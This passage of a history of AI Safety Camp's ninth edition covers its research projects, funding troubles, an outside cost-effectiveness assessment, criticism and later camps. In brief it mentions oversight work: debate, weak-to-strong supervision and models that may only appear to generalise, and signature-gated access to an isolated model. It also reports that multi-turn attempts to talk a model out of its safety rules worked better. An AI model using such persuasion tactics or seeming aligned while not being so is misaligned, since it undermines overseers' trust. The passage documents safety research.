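The remaining three agent foundations projects left no credited output. Sahil wanted to study settings where acting takes almost no time or resources, such as chemical signalling in cells. He hoped this would clarify what happens inside minds and how an AI system might come to care about the right things. Bricman planned to detect agents in raw data without first telling the software how to divide the world into variables. He planned to test whether the method could recover agents that researchers had placed in simulated environments.

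Mayer had the most ambitious goal of the three. He wanted to work out the algorithms of intelligence and write them as an ordinary program, like a sorting algorithm, so that people could understand the whole system. Ideally, the system would be capable of a "pivotal act", an intervention large enough to end the danger from other AI. A team of three or four people working part-time for three months could at best have made a start.

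Bricman's other project was about *debate*, in which language models argue against each other before a judge. Debate is useful for safety only if the judge can tell who is closer to the truth. One of his ideas was to extend an existing method for reading a model's beliefs from its activations. That method checks that the model's confidence in a statement and its confidence in the negation add up to one. Bricman wanted to require consistency across other logical combinations too, which would make it harder for a false reading to pass.

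Watson's team worked on letting people describe their values through rating scales. Software would convert their responses into numbers for fine-tuning. Watson had led a related project at the eighth camp. The team told the camp it planned to publish a paper on its experiments.

### Could AI do the alignment research?

Cirstea's team reviewed research relevant to automating alignment research, with OpenAI's "superalignment" plan as its main example. OpenAI planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research and use it to help align more capable systems. People would then have to supervise work they could not fully check.

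Two of the team's posts are about that difficulty. *A Review of Weak to Strong Generalization*, from March 2024, covers experiments in which a strong model learns from the imperfect answers of a weaker model, which stands in for human supervisors. The strong model may outperform the weaker one. A post from February reviews the paper *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. If models can learn to solve hard problems by training on easy ones, people only need to provide reliable answers for the easy ones.

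Both approaches are encouraging for automation, but researchers can measure them only on tasks where they already know the right answers. Much of alignment research has no known answers, and a model that has learned to give convincing ones might appear to have generalised well.

The third credited post reviews explanations of *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A fourth post, on models that write out their reasoning, appeared on LessWrong in July 2024 under the AI Safety Camp tag. In its list, the camp credits eight AISC9 participants besides Cirstea and seven people from SPAR and another program, MARS, so the reviews are also a joint result of the three programs.

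These reviews have become outdated faster than most of the camp's work. By late 2026, AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading labs. Little doubt remains that AI can contribute to research, but checking its work is still a problem.

### Law, lobbying and limits on models

Ellen's stream contained four projects, including one that he led. Williams's project had the most cautious plan of the four. His team would first check whether organised messages to Congress work, then develop a strategy for messages about AI, and run a campaign only if time allowed. The team completed the first step with *Talking to Congress: Can constituents contacting their legislator influence policy?*, published on 7 March 2024, less than eight weeks into the research period. No credited output covers the strategy or a campaign. The second step mattered as well, because evidence that legislators respond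 to constituents would not show which messages about AI would help.

Ellen argued that court injunctions over copyrighted data would force companies to pause the training and deployment of large models. His project sought lawyers to file takedown requests and prepare a case in the EU, and programmers to build a tool that would tell artists and writers whether a dataset contained their work. The credited result is a draft paper, *MILD: Minimal Item-Level Documentation of Training Data*, by Marcel Mir, Alex Champandard and Ellen. The camp lists it under its own name, but it probably came from this project. A record of each item in a training set would help people find out whether a company had used their work.

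Krawczuk's project used the *operational design domain*, a safety-engineering term for the conditions in which a system is designed to work. He compared current alignment methods to blacklists of bad behaviour and proposed a whitelist instead, which would restrict the model to approved uses. A whitelist is easier to check, but it gives up some of the flexibility that makes general-purpose models attractive. The team planned to show that the approach was affordable and effective. The camp lists the project's code.

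Penny's Luddite Pro was a news website about AI in society. It already had plenty of articles, and he was looking for journalists, designers and people who could help it reach more readers. He also planned to offer form letters to Congress and the US Copyright Office.

Two projects in Linsefors's stream also dealt with the control and effects of powerful models. Tiwari proposed keeping a model on isolated hardware and having it answer only queries with a valid cryptographic signature. The system could produce signatures only for queries that satisfied an agreed safety policy. This would make it harder for a company's own staff to bypass the rules, and would leave a record for auditors. But the scheme would still need a way to identify dangerous queries, which cryptography cannot provide. Claybrough's team studied how to protect jobs and incomes if AGI disrupted the economy, and was still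 drafting its results when it reported to the camp.

### Handing over the unconference

Linsefors had run the Virtual AI Safety Unconference several times and did not want to organise the next one. She offered to teach two people how to do it, provided they did all the work. She warned applicants that she had not been very good at delegating and that they would need to be good at getting information out of her.

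The event ran from 23 to 26 May 2024. Horizon Omega, its co-organiser, counted 400 registrations, up from about 280 in 2023. Only 140 to 150 people joined the event's chat server, and roughly 60 to 100 took part in sessions. The event had 40 sessions, one fewer than the year before, and the organisers published 23 recordings. The camp paid some of the team's stipends, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund covered prizes and more of the organisers' time.

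Nineteen people, who had attended 4.5 sessions on average, answered the survey afterwards. Based on the percentages, twelve found the event somewhat better than what they would otherwise have done, four found it significantly more valuable, two called it "a game changer" and one called it a waste of time. These answers probably overstate how useful the event was to the typical registrant, since most registrants never attended a session.

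The organisers estimated that the event had led to 30 to 100 lasting new contacts, based on an average of 1.8 per respondent. They criticised their own system for matching participants, which had too little information because the registration form had asked too few questions. They also wanted more senior researchers to attend. But the series had continued under other organisers, as Linsefors had wanted, and they were already planning another event.

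## How the edition was judged and what followed

Linsefors and Ellen worked unpaid on AISC9 because the camp could no longer use much of its money. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. FTX's administrators could demand the money back, so the organisers froze $255,000 to cover possible claims. In June 2023 they had to freeze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator left. They had $99,000 for stipends from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker, but nothing for salaries or a tenth camp.

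### The appeal for funds

In December 2023 the organisers published sample budgets for the next camp, with salaries of $7,000 per person per month:

| | Budget version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' pay | $56,000 (two people, four months) | $126,000 (three people, six months) |
| Participants' stipends | None | $185,000 |
| Software and other costs | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $58,000 | $313,000 |

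In the cheaper version, the organisers would get the projects started and then leave the teams to themselves. They would have no paid time to evaluate or improve the camp.

Donations came in slowly. On 24 January, Ellen and Linsefors (2024) wrote in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they could not afford to volunteer again and would not run a tenth edition without funding. One private donor, Lucius Bushnaq, had given €5,000. Bushnaq, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, had attended the 2022 camp and wrote that without it he would probably never have gone into AI safety. Five other donors had pledged $7,000 on the crowdfunding site Manifund, but the pledges would lapse unless the total there reached $28,000, enough to pay two organisers for two months.

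### Arb's assessment of earlier camps

The appeal quoted an early result from the assessment that the organisers had commissioned from Arb Research for $10,000. Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are alumni of the camp. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, did the investigation, but both directors and both organisers could comment before publication. Ellen agreed that this was a reason to take the findings "with a grain of salt".

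Holton and Yagudin surveyed participants from all earlier camps to find out how many had become AI safety researchers because of the camp. They got 24 replies, from about a tenth of all participants. Four respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight more said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it, so the true share for whom the camp was pivotal is probably lower than four in 24. If it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the share would be 1.6 percent.

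To avoid this bias, the researchers also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had done so since, not counting their camp project or its continuations. Removing those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left eight people, or 7.9 percent of the sample, whose careers had plausibly changed direction. From this the researchers estimated, with 70 percent confidence, that 5–10 percent of participants would become researchers because of the camp.

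The cost per new researcher is the yearly budget divided by the number of participants who become researchers. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 or $300,000, close to the two versions above.

| Yearly budget | 5% become researchers | 10% become researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The organisers quoted the two middle figures, $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, the assessment gives $53,000 as the average yearly cost of Long-Term Future Fund grants that pay people to build skills in AI safety.

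These figures are rough, partly because the calculation assumes that a minimal camp with no stipends is as likely to produce researchers as one that costs five times as much. At the survey's lower bound of 1.6 percent, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000. The eight cases also depend on judgements about what people would have done otherwise, and the study did not assess the quality of anyone's research.

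It also could not measure the results of AISC9, which had only just begun. The calculation used the ninth camp only to indicate how large future camps might be. The 7.9 percent came from three camps, none of which used the research-lead format. The estimate is evidence that the camp had worked for some people in the past, but it does not show whether the new format worked.

A commenter from MATS, a selective, full-time program that pairs junior researchers with established mentors, thought the study had missed some of the benefits. MATS expects much of its own effect to come from speeding up people who would have entered the field anyway, and this effect is left out when counting only people who entered because of a program. The commenter added that some people had learned to lead projects at the camp, and argued that the field's greatest shortage was of good project leads. Holton replied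 that, to keep the estimate conservative, he had left out effects he could not measure.

### Critics and replies

The appeal also prompted criticism of the camp. In January 2024, Oliver Habryka, who had assessed it for the Long-Term Future Fund, explained why he had recommended against a grant. Almost none of the research leads and teams he looked at excited him. He considered funding the few he liked but decided there were too few. The leads seemed to him much weaker than in past years, so he was unwilling to rely on the camp's earlier record.

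Habryka thought he had reviewed the virtual camp of 2023, the eighth edition, so his comment does not judge the 29 proposals for AISC9, although he expected less of all camps after 2021. Bushnaq had looked briefly at the AISC9 projects and found them no worse on average than those of his own year, which had come from established mentors. Neither man gave examples. Linsefors answered doubts about project quality by defending her loose acceptance test, though she also reported that one participant in the eighth camp regretted joining because they would have learned more by spending the time differently.

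Thomas Kwa, another commenter, thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason for saying no. He noted that only two of the papers the camp listed were from 2022 or later, one in what he called a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. This was a weak result for a program whose latest edition had 52 participants. Bushnaq answered that the list had only eight papers since 2018, so the rate had hardly changed. The rate was about one and a half papers a year through 2021 and one a year after that, and these numbers are too small to show a trend.

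Linsefors's broader reply was that most of the camp's value lies in training, and that the list left out everything alumni published later. This is reasonable for a part-time program for newcomers, but it makes failure hard to recognise, because the benefits may take years to appear and other programs will have contributed to them. Ellen did say he would be concerned if papers, grants and jobs fell relative to the camp's size in later editions. Kwa wanted to add up the value of recent alumni's later research, since a few people usually account for most of it, but he didn't have time. Linsefors thought this was a fair measure but much more work. The papers from AISC9, including the one on immunization in the *Findings* of EMNLP, came out after this exchange.

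Kwa also thought that MATS now attracted the best applicants and that the camp might be wasting the time of scarce mentors. Linsefors accepted that the camp's participants were less skilled on average. She said this was intentional, because MATS cannot take everyone worth training and its selection must sometimes be wrong. Some people attend the camp first and get into MATS later. The camp also uses few established mentors, since it finds its leads through open applications. People with jobs can take part.

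Marius Hobbhahn, who had done both programs, found MATS more valuable but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant, which she put at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and, as a guess, $50,000 for MATS. By those figures, the camp is between 17 and 83 times cheaper. The comparison doesn't show which program produces more good research per dollar, because neither had measured this and the two take people at different stages.

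#### Fears about advocacy

Peter Barnett, who attended in 2021, thought the camp was probably good overall but worried about Ellen's stream. Three of its four projects seemed to him to involve communication, politics or advocacy, which, if done badly, could make people who work on AI safety look "crazy, uninformed, or careless". Newcomers might also not realise how unusual the stream's views were within the field. For example, he would have preferred a report on how lawyers and programmers could stop AI companies from using people's data over an attempt to organise those lawyers and programmers.

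Holton and Yagudin's estimate is no help here, because they assumed that the camp had no negative effects on participants or the field.

Ellen replied that he had kept the scope of each project narrow. The copyright project, for instance, would support legal action under existing law, and Tristan Williams's project would assess possible campaigns of messages to Congress without carrying them out. Ellen had considered Williams's project borderline and accepted it on condition that its lead recruited people with experience in policy communication.

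The November 2023 plans had gone somewhat further, allowing for a campaign and form letters to Congress. But the Congress project's only credited output was a report, much the kind of work Barnett had asked for.

Part of the concern was about Ellen himself. He had promoted essays arguing that nobody can keep AGI under control. Kwa was 90 percent sure that some of this writing was crankery, and doubted that Ellen could tell such work from good research. Ellen defended the argument but conceded that he had shared some of the essays before they were clear enough. Linsefors pointed out that most of the projects were in her own stream. This limits how much Ellen's judgement could affect the research at AISC9, but his reputation could still affect the camp's.

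### The organisers' verdict

The day after the final talks, Linsefors announced that AISC9 had been a success, "as usual". She was proud that two people had run the camp's largest edition. The appeal had raised just enough to pay them both for one more, but the stipend fund was empty or nearly empty. She said individual feedback on proposals was the biggest bottleneck and asked for volunteers who knew particular research areas to help. The organisers could also have addressed some of Habryka's complaint at the feedback stage.

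Her post gives no measure of success other than the size of the camp. Neither the post nor the later fundraisers include survey results from AISC9 participants, so the evidence from participants consists of individual accounts, mostly from people supporting a fundraising appeal.

Two such accounts appear under AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for the eleventh edition. Marcel Mir joined the copyright project just after finishing a law degree. The team's proposal became a submission to a consultation by the EU's AI Office. Mir called the camp his way into AI governance, and he was about to start a job in Brussels at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Williams wrote that two members of his team had gone from an interest in AI safety to focusing on it, and that at least one of them gave the project much of the credit. He believed he had too little experience to have led a project at SPAR.

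The same fundraiser lists $1.4 million in grants that projects from all editions later received. Two of these grants, of $10,000 each, went to AISC9 projects, one for data disclosure and the other for the unconference. A single project from the eighth camp had received $594,000. The list dates from less than a year after AISC9 ended.

### The tenth camp and a change of organisers

The organisers eventually collected $103,000 for the tenth camp. Manifund donors gave $65,500, other private donors $7,500, and individual grantors working with SFF $30,000, though SFF made no main grant. The camp ran from January to April 2025 with 32 projects, and its leads accepted 192 of 420 applicants. Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, joined as a third organiser.

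AI Safety Camp published the results in September 2025. One team found that larger language models update their stated beliefs more consistently with the laws of probability. Another found that attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules work better over several messages than in one. Others reported preliminary or inconclusive results. Alice Rigg, Nell Watson and Johannes Mayer, who had all led AISC9 projects, led teams again. Łukasz Bartoszcze, who had been a member of Domenic Rosati's AISC9 team, also led a team.

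In January 2025, after someone complained that the camp had never properly explained how it was meant to help, Linsefors ranked its benefits in *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*. She put learning by doing first, then finding collaborators, the projects' direct outputs, and the chance for participants to test whether the work suited them. She thought the move online had weakened contact between teams, since most participants were too busy to meet anyone outside their own team. She named the projects led by Rigg, Rosati and Jobst Heitzig as examples of good outputs from AISC9.

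Linsefors also announced that she would stop organising after the tenth camp, partly because she gets restless running the same program repeatedly. Her departure worried at least one donor. Austin Chen gave a small sum towards the eleventh edition but held back from giving more because he was unsure why other funders weren't supporting it and disliked the campaign to stop or pause AI. Ellen replied that other projects outnumbered the stop-and-pause ones by about five to one.

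### The eleventh camp and plans for a twelfth

That ratio had changed by the eleventh camp, which ran from January to April 2026. Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 research proposals, and the number of stop-and-pause projects doubled to ten, according to AI Safety Camp's donation page. Kralisch rejected about two fifths of the research proposals, while Linsefors had rejected a fifth for AISC9. Advocacy also became more direct. A team at the tenth camp spent three months handing out flyers in San Francisco, and AI Safety Camp's list of projects for the eleventh includes one that recruited local organisers for nonviolent resistance to AI development. Ellen's defence of the AISC9 projects, that their scope was limited, fits these later projects less well.

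AI Safety Camp remained short of money. When it invited people to lead projects in September 2025, it had no funds for stipends. SFF later offered to match up to $110,000 in donations. By early 2026 the camp was raising money for a twelfth edition, with $90,000 of the matching offer still unused and a deadline of 31 March. The camp estimated that a basic edition would cost up to $126,000, including some money for the teams' tools and computing. If it raised more, it would try to hire another organiser.

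The organisers also promised to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously. Chris Leong, one of the tenth camp's leads, had asked for stricter selection, arguing that newcomers cannot easily judge a project's value. Linsefors had replied that every project already needed a plausible account of its impact.

It is unclear from the fundraiser whether the organisers raised enough money for the twelfth camp. If they did, and kept to their usual calendar, it would begin in January 2027.
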